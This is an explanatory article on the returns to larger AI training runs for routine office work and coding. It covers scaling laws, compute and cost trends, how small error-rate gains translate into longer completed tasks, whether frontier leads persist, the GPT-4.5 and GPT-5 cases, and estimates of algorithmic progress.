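# Do ever-larger AI training runs still pay off for routine knowledge work and coding?

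## What does a larger training run buy, and what are diminishing returns?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the coding tools that many programmers use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have made their models more capable partly by using more computation to build them, and the cost has grown several times over with each generation. Meanwhile, small, cheap models already handle many everyday jobs, such as summarising a meeting or writing a short script. Whether the extra computation still pays off for routine office work and programming depends on how we define "pays off" and several other terms that people use loosely.

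### The training run

A training run is the process that produces a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast body of text and code, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in both stages.

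Model size is the number of parameters, a different quantity from training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a big model on little text or a small one on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches in work done at DeepMind. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

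Some developers have since gone much further in that direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use, it adds, may deliberately overtrain a small model because it is cheap to run, so a large training run can produce a small model.

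Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model a quarter the size uses about a quarter as much per token, regardless of how much compute went into training it. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens and often does better, with no change to its training. Tools such as web search, or software that runs the model's code and returns the error messages, can also improve results. Better methods and data produce a better model from the same number of training operations. Researchers multiply training compute by these gains to get effective compute.

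### The scaling law for loss

The most regular thing that a larger run buys is lower loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one in ten the loss would be 2.3. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss changes as training compute grows:

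L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The constant A sets the size of the gap above the floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as compute grows. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by the same proportion.

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential version of this formula. It had no floor and a compute exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually, and advised putting most of any new compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the fixed training schedule in the earlier work. Their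 fit had a floor of 1.69 plus two gap terms, one shrinking with parameters as N^(−0.34) and the other with tokens as D^(−0.28). When a developer splits compute optimally between N and D, both terms fall at the same rate, and the formula reduces to the single-variable form above with α = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

That exponent was somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, so α is about 0.18. This small change matters because halving the gap takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, a formula that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) sets out. The original exponents give about 90 times, the figure that Fogelson, Brown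 and colleagues (2026) still use in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, while the corrected ones give about 49 times.

The corrected fit puts Chinchilla 0.157 above the floor. Carrying the curve forward from there gives the following, with Chinchilla's training compute as one unit:

| Training compute | Gap above the floor | Fall since the previous row | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | – | – |
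| 10 | 0.104 | 0.053 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.00039 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.000026 |

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the law, so they are best read as an illustration of the curve's shape. The law also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict text, so a run that devotes much of its compute to it may not follow this curve. How a lower loss translates into success on tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, is a separate question.

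### How fast the runs have grown

Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The estimate comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Developers increased compute by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones.

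Cost has grown more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computation each year. The same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. That is close to the compute figure, which is reassuring, though the dashboard doesn't show how it estimated cost. Other estimates are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted hardware, energy and staff, and found that costs for the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *The price of the frontier*, a personal dashboard by Poleg, shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising only about tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or roughly doubling each year. It draws on Epoch AI's database and tracks the highest published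 estimate, so it misses any expensive run without one. The public record supports only a rough range of twofold to 3.5-fold growth a year.

Public information about recent training runs is thin because developers withhold it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which documents models up to 2025, shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. As far as public documents show, the developers of closed 2026 models (those whose parameters are not public) disclose neither training compute nor cost. Outside estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, took 1.5×10^26 FLOP to train, but it labels the figure "Speculative" and considers anything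 from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 probable. The largest run in its July 2026 summary is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 850 times Chinchilla's compute and near the bottom row of the table.

All these figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Companies also pay for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. A newer and better model may not come from a larger final run. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, had a smaller final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although its development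 as a whole likely took more compute.

With training compute growing fivefold a year, the 49-fold increase needed to halve the gap in loss under the scaling law takes about two and a half years. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year over that period, the last run costs roughly 20 times as much as the first.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People use "diminishing returns" for three different claims, and often offer evidence for one as though it supported another.

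One claim is that each further unit of compute yields less improvement than the one before. This is true of every power law here. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* derives it from the slope of the curve, which is proportional to C^(−α−1) and so always falls as compute, C, grows. In the last column of the table, each tenfold increase in compute leaves an added unit yielding about one-fifteenth as much improvement. But this was just as true in 2020, before most of the gains were made, and developers multiply compute rather than adding it by the unit.

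Each further *tenfold increase* also lowers the loss by less than the one before, as the shrinking steps in the third column show. Whether task scores follow the same pattern depends on the task and on the scale used to measure them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an early example from code generation. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of generated programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The projection was only about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The gains are therefore ten points, then five, then ten more spread over three tenfold steps. Much of the decline disappears if we measure failures instead, because after the first step each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. CSET added that actual pass rates had already beaten these projections, since users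 had found cleverer ways to apply existing models. It also saw early signs that the growth of the largest runs was slowing, but Epoch AI's figures do not support this.

The remaining claim is that an equal improvement is worth less to the user than it used to be. No scaling law can settle this, because the answer depends on the user's work. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks on their own. One must check the agent's work every few hours and wants everything it does between checks to be right. Her success rate cannot pass 100%, so in time she notices less and less difference between the most expensive models and those that only keep up with general progress in chips and methods. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. That length of time has no such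 ceiling, so larger models continue to help him.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false, even in a single example. In an invented case, three bookkeeping models get 8%, 4% and 2% of ledger entries wrong, and each comes from a training run ten times larger than the last. If the first run uses one unit of compute, the step from 8% to 4% removes four percentage points of error for nine added units, and the step from 4% to 2% removes two points for 90. The return per added unit of compute has fallen by a factor of 20. The return per tenfold increase has halved in percentage points, but it hasn't fallen in proportional terms, because each step halves the error rate.

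Suppose a firm has a clerk recheck every entry until errors fall to 2%. The firm saves no wages from the larger improvement, but it saves the whole cost of rechecking after the smaller one. A firm that can tolerate 4% errors saves money earlier and has little use for the third model. CSET makes a similar point when it warns that relatively small improvements may "unlock" valuable capabilities. A flattening curve of scores alone is therefore weak evidence that bigger models have stopped being worth more.

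### Routine, long and hard

The value of a larger run also depends on whether the work is routine, long, or hard, which everyday usage often conflates. Here, a routine task is one that trained workers do often, that takes minutes to a few hours, and whose result is easy to judge. A long task has many dependent steps, whether or not any of them is difficult. A hard problem is one that few experts can solve, however many steps it takes.

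A monthly account reconciliation is long but routine. A bookkeeper matches hundreds of bank transactions to the ledger, and one wrong match can cause later errors, but any trained bookkeeper can do the job and check whether the totals agree. Proving a short unsolved lemma, a minor statement that a mathematician needs for a larger proof, is brief but hard. The proof may fill only half a page even though nobody who looked for it has found it. Answering a customer's question about a refund is brief and routine, while a research project that takes a team a year is usually both long and hard.

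The reconciliation and the lemma go wrong in different ways. In the reconciliation, the model may slip on one of hundreds of easy steps, so a model that slips slightly less often may finish many more reconciliations without error. On the lemma, the model may never find the idea, and making fewer slips won't help it do so. Fogelson and colleagues' two engineers could both be writing ordinary code, but they differ in how long the agent works before somebody checks it. Many tests of "complex" work mix length and difficulty, because tasks that take experts longer are often harder too. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a larger run made the model less prone to slips or better at finding difficult ideas.

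## Why can the same improvement look small on one measure and large on another?

Suppose a larger training run halves a model's error rate on easy steps, from 1% to 0.5%. Its score on a test of single-step questions rises by half a percentage point. But on a monthly reconciliation with a hundred entries, where one wrong match spoils the result, its chance of success rises from about 37% to 61%, assuming errors are independent. The improvement looks larger on the reconciliation because the model must get all hundred entries right.

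### From loss to a score

The scaling law predicts loss, which no bookkeeper ever sees. Fogelson and colleagues convert it into a score as follows. Take the part of the loss above the floor, A·C^(−α), and call it G, for gap. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a model on a task where the floor is close to zero produces the right token with probability e^(−G). An answer of T tokens is right only if every token is right, so if we treat the tokens as independent we can multiply:

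score = (e^(−G))^T = e^(−GT)

When GT is small, e^(−GT) is about 1 − GT, so the error rate is about GT and follows the same power law as the gap in loss. Halving the error therefore takes the same multiple of compute as halving the gap. The worked figures below use the 90-fold multiple from the original Chinchilla exponents; the corrected 49-fold multiple would not change the argument.

The score rises unevenly even when the gap shrinks steadily. A model with a GT of 4 scores 2%, and repeatedly halving the gap raises the score to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78%, 88% and 94%. Each halving takes the same multiple of compute, but the gains are 12, 23, 24, 17, 10 and 6 points. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at about 37%. When a benchmark score seems to take off and then stall, the error rate may have been falling steadily throughout.

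Fogelson and colleagues also look at the logarithm of 1/error, which engineers call the number of nines. A system that is 90% reliable has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The number of nines rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, but the slope is shallow. If halving the error takes 90 times as much compute, adding a nine takes about three million times as much, with everything else held fixed.

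The main weakness of this derivation is that it ignores the floor. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the floor for ordinary text is more than ten times the model's gap above it, because a sentence can usually continue in many acceptable ways. Ignoring the floor is reasonable for a ledger total, which has one right answer, but much less reasonable for a meeting summary. The derivation also assumes that loss on the tokens that matter for the task falls at the same rate as average loss on text, which often isn't true.

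### From step accuracy to task length

The same multiplication works for the steps of a longer task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right in a row with probability p^n. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. When the step error ε = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is about −ε, so H is about ln(1/s)/ε. Halving the step error therefore roughly doubles the length H, for any required success rate s.

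| Step error | Training compute | One-step task | 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90 | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 8,100 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |

The 100-step column shows gains of 23 and 24 points because a task of that length puts the model on the steep middle of the S-curve. The one-step column alone would suggest that the same model already had little room to improve at the top row. If the task were 10,000 steps long, all three rows would show scores of practically zero.

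The required success rate matters too. If a user needs the work to be right 80% of the time, the task lengths are 11, 22 and 45 steps. At 99%, they are less than one step, one step and two steps. The length still doubles each time, but a firm that needs near-certainty without checking the work gains very little from it.

The return per added unit of compute still falls when progress is measured by task length. Length doubles each time compute grows 90-fold, so the first 89 added units of compute add about 35 steps and the next 8,010 add about 69, which is a 45-fold drop in the return per unit. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the task a model can manage about 43% longer, so the number of extra steps grows each time. The "illusion" in the title concerns only the step from accuracy to length, because the step from compute to accuracy does have diminishing returns.

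The arithmetic also doesn't match the speed of recent progress. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes about 2.8 years. METR, a research group that measures the length of task AI systems can complete, originally found that length doubling about every seven months. On these assumptions, larger pretraining runs can't explain that pace, so either other improvements caused much of the progress or the assumptions are wrong.

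### When steps are not independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. Each assumption fails in practice, and some of these failures make the formula's result too high while others make it too low.

Step accuracy can fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. A small decline in step accuracy can noticeably reduce success on a long task. With a 0.5% error rate on every step, a model completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If the rate rises to 1% for the last fifty steps, success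 drops to 47%.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. If the model in the middle row of the table has a check that catches and repairs half its mistakes, such as a running comparison with the bank balance, its effective error falls from 1% to 0.5%. By this arithmetic, the check reduces error as much as a 90-fold larger training run would. Programmers have many such checks because they can run code against tests that give a clear pass or fail.

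Errors also cluster. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of a firm's ledgers, which are clean, but has a 2% chance of error at each step on the other half, which are messy. The average error rate is 1% per step, but the model completes 57% of the 100-entry ledgers, compared with 37% if errors were spread evenly. Halving the error rate on the messy ledgers raises that to 68%, a gain of 11 or 12 points instead of the 24 in the table. For the same average error rate, clustering therefore raises the smaller model's completion rate on long tasks and reduces the gain from a larger training run.

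There is a hint of this in real measurements. Under the formula, the length a model completes half the time should be 3.1 times the length it completes 80% of the time. The ratio in METR's data, which Fogelson and colleagues use for a projection, is about five. METR measures length in human working time and mixes different kinds of tasks, so we would expect a wider spread if some tasks of a given length are much harder than others. A single hard step can also cap a model's success rate. If the model has only an even chance on one step out of a hundred, making fewer slips on the ninety-nine easy ones cannot raise its overall success rate above 50%.

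### Which gaps close and which stay open

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that improve at the same time, one spending ever more on training and the other keeping to a fixed budget. It argues that the developer with the fixed budget catches up.

They use a scaling law of the familiar form, with L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, and start both developers at $1,000. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, and both developers share these gains. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The large one also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, for total growth of 14-fold. The gap in loss is then

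A·(3.9^t·C₀)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the shared starting point and t is time in years. Both terms shrink towards zero, the large developer's faster. With these values the gap opens for a little over three years, peaks at about 24% of the distance that originally separated both models from the floor, and then closes. It is down to about 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. Under the shallower exponent from Kaplan and colleagues the peak comes only after about ten years, so the timing is soft even if the shape isn't.

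Gundlach and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the large developer's lead for scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The lead lasts longer when they require several correct answers in a row. Their data on real models are mixed. Models at a fixed price per token converged quickly on the best scores, but a comparison by parameter count was inconclusive and tentatively showed a constant or widening gap. The price result is weak support for the theory, since an expensive training run can produce a good model that is cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues limit the argument to models that learn from a fixed body of text, and are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models that train on data they generate themselves.

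A year later the same group, now with Fogelson as first author, asked which performance measures the argument covers. Let P(C) be any smooth measure that never falls as effective compute C grows. One developer's compute grows as a^t·C₀ and the other's as b^t·C₀, where b > a > 1. The question is whether the performance gap, P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀), shrinks to zero as t increases.

If P has a ceiling, both developers' scores climb towards the same limit, so the difference between them must shrink towards zero. This applies to every percentage score, however difficult the test.

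If P has no ceiling, the answer depends on how fast it grows, and the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm of the two compute figures gives t·log b + log C₀ and t·log a + log C₀. Over time their ratio settles at log b/log a. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference, log(log b/log a), which is about 0.66 for the growth rates above. A measure that grows exactly like log log C thus keeps a fixed gap forever. If it grows more slowly, the gap closes even without a ceiling, and if it grows faster, the gap widens without limit. (The theorem adds a technical condition, that the slope of P against log log C must eventually move in only one direction.)

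This is an extremely low bar, since raising compute a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, raises log log C by only about 3%. The number of nines grows faster than that, like log C, so the frontier's lead in nines increases steadily. Task length under the formula above grows like a power of C, so the lead in task length increases exponentially. Yet the error rate used to calculate both measures converges.

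The two software engineers in the paper differ in this way. If one checks her agent's work every ten steps, the chance that she finds everything in order rises from 82% to 90% to 95% down the rows of the table, and soon there will be little left to gain. Her colleague wants the agent to run alone for as long as possible, and the number of steps he gets rises from 34 to 69 to 138. Her measure depends on her habits, though, and if better models lead her to check once a day instead of every few hours, she will have switched to his.

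The strength ratings of chess programs, for example, may keep rising with more compute. But a budget smartphone now beats any world champion, and the differences between programs stopped mattering long ago to someone who only wants to beat a human.

The theorem gives no date for convergence. In an illustrative projection by Fogelson and colleagues, the fixed-budget developer moves at 55% of the frontier's pace, so it needs ten years to reach what the frontier reached in five and a half. Its delay in years keeps growing, but its scores still catch up because the frontier's later progress barely raises a score that is already close to 100%. The framework doesn't cover contests in which only the best model wins, since a tiny lead can still win the whole prize. Scores can also level off on a scale without a ceiling, as ratings in some board games do when programs get more inference compute.

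### Common skills first, rare skills later

A single error rate doesn't show which mistakes a larger training run removes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact, a small algorithm or a grammatical habit. In this account, a model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the frequently used pieces first because they reduce loss most.

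Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill falls as k^(−(1+β)), much as word frequencies do. After a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^(−β), which is a power law. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the remaining loss also follows a power law in model size. With β = 0.4, halving the remaining loss takes nearly six times as many skills, and the new ones are all rarer than those the model already had.

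Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, with 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed this pattern. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the jumps averaged out to a smooth curve. The results for language models were less clear. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, not at one, so the researchers suppose that most predictions draw on many skills at once. They call their evidence from language models tentative.

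Two newer experiments support parts of the account. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training and went flat again. The spread of those drops over time was enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. Their method fits one main drop to each token, so it can't rule out the smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw. Using the timing of the drops to give more weight to text that the model was about to learn cut validation loss 11% faster.

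In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) directly controlled how often a task appeared in the training data. They invented two small tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text, mixed them in at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches, and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. All the models learned the frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In the small models, updates from common material overwrote what little they had learned from one rare example before the next appeared. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse, which fits that explanation.

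Huang and colleagues' theory implies that a smaller model cannot learn everything a larger one learns from the same mix of text, however long it trains. They did not test models anywhere near the frontier, or small models trained for unusually long. They note that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than adding parameters.

Small models probably already have the skills for common office tasks, such as writing an email about a refund, and larger training runs probably add mostly rare skills. But some tasks that are routine in an office are rare in the training data. For example, a bookkeeper may spend every Friday using an obscure accounting package that hardly anyone has written about online. A larger model, or a small one with the right extra training, could make a clear difference there.

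The order in which models learn skills depends on more than the skills' frequency. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent, when many build on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a "domino" model in which skills are learned in sequence, which leads to a different scaling exponent. More compute also doesn't always bring more rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so a bigger model gains less when fresh text runs short.

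### How well loss predicts particular tasks

If larger runs lower the average loss partly by adding rare skills, a given user's task may improve a lot, a little or not at all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, fluctuated or showed no trend.

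A task whose scores jump suddenly may still benefit enormously from scale, even if results from smaller models would not have predicted the jump. Some of the irregularity also came from the measurement. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one group of models because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one research group's results and followed a smooth curve in another's. On a test of conversational questions, which of two training datasets did better depended on the text the researchers used to measure loss. All these results come from two existing collections of models, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better technique may remove some of the irregularity.

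Two of the same researchers have since become more hopeful about predicting loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models of 4 million parameters, provided that the training settings are tuned thoroughly. They could not fit a reliable law with 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They warn that extrapolating to much larger models still compounds small errors. To link loss to task performance, they rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal. A developer can therefore use loss to compare its own small and large runs on one dataset, but this evidence doesn't justify an outsider using loss to compare two companies' models.

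Other researchers skip loss and fit benchmark scores directly to training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does this across 48 training budgets, looking for one formula that suits many popular benchmarks. It cautions that a benchmark's curve depends heavily on its mix of questions, so a formula that fits the total may describe none of the individual questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a score near the top of the range that models with a given pretraining budget reach after post-training. This estimate describes what good post-training can achieve with that budget, which is more useful than an average to a developer planning a run, but a particular model may fall well short of it.

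## How much of recent progress came from larger training runs?

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the largest pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had brought smaller gains than the companies expected. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the time, collects the details, which came from anonymous employees. OpenAI's next model, Orion, matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was progressing slowly, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, whose performance fell short of expectations for its size and cost. High-quality training text was also getting harder to find. OpenAI tried using AI-generated text, but this made Orion too similar to earlier models.

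Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own laboratory, thought the age of scaling had ended. Business customers had less reason to care. In Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner said that available models already far exceeded what companies used them for, and companies mostly wanted lower costs and fewer false answers.

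Comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 was a poor test of scaling, because Orion's should have been smaller even if the scaling law held perfectly. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates that GPT-4 used about 80 times GPT-3's training compute, and that Orion, released as GPT-4.5, used about ten times GPT-4's. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, an 80-fold increase cuts the gap between a model's loss and its floor by 55%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 34%.

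A new model also differs from the last in its data, training methods, how long it reasons and which tools it uses. Its performance, whether better or disappointing, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale. Experiments with office workers and measurements of time horizons have the same problem, because they mostly compare models released at different times.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and announced about six weeks later that it would withdraw the model. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's launch comparisons, GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much.

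GPT-4.5 was a commercial failure, but the extra pretraining still improved the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and o3-mini 2.29. Most users had moved to GPT-4o by 2025, so they saw only the gain from 1.77 to 2.09 rather than the full gain over GPT-4.

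To check whether the gain was as large as expected, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as the trend predicted for its estimated compute. The test is rough because it applies one company's curve to another company's model, and OpenAI had also had two years to improve its post-training. But the result doesn't support the idea that pretraining had stopped working.

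GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5, though its final training run was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods that achieve the same improvement with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the article's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. The tenfold reduction is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark.

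OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, which take longer on a larger model, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

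GPT-5 is therefore evidence that post-training was a better use of compute than pretraining in 2025, which could be true even if returns to pretraining hadn't changed. Other evidence counts more strongly against larger runs. Grok 4 had the largest known training run of its time but only tied with o3 on Ho and colleagues' scale, though some observers blamed xAI's weaker methods. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, makes the stronger, still unconfirmed claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. If so, eighteen months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone.

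Scaling up post-training has a limit, because tripling it adds much more to the total cost when it makes up half of that cost than when it makes up 1%. Epoch AI expected growth in post-training to slow by about September 2026, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders can't check the second prediction without a figure for its training compute.

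### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure progress from better methods and data by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the older standard estimate, estimates that it falls to a third each year. This estimate covers only pretraining up to 2023.

Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold a year. They assume that

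capability = k·log(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b stands for the quality of methods and data. They measured k within families of Llama models that shared one training recipe, so that only compute varied, and got an average of 0.168. They then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to have the same effect.

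Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year overall, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the rise. The range for their contribution is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, mostly because the estimate of k depends on only twelve models.

Compute may have accounted for a smaller share of progress recently. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. With k at 0.168, tripling compute adds about 0.18 to capability. o3 is 0.91 above GPT-4 on the same scale, so tripling the compute of the final training run would explain about a fifth of the difference. This calculation is rough because it applies a slope from Llama models to o3, which reasons at length.

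*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level and fits a line to the decline between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the lines puts the decline at about 60-fold a year, and the median puts it at 16-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

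This figure measures how quickly others catch up with a capability somebody has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, and that the analysis ignores the inference compute reasoning models use. One also suspected that a few wasteful early models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama, the average dropped to 44-fold, but the median didn't change.

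Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead trained small models with and without important innovations of the past decade, and found that most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual combined saving was 7.9-fold.

The exception was the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to transformers and the later move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. That total is about 2.1-fold a year. A developer that never enlarged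 its training runs would have gained far less.

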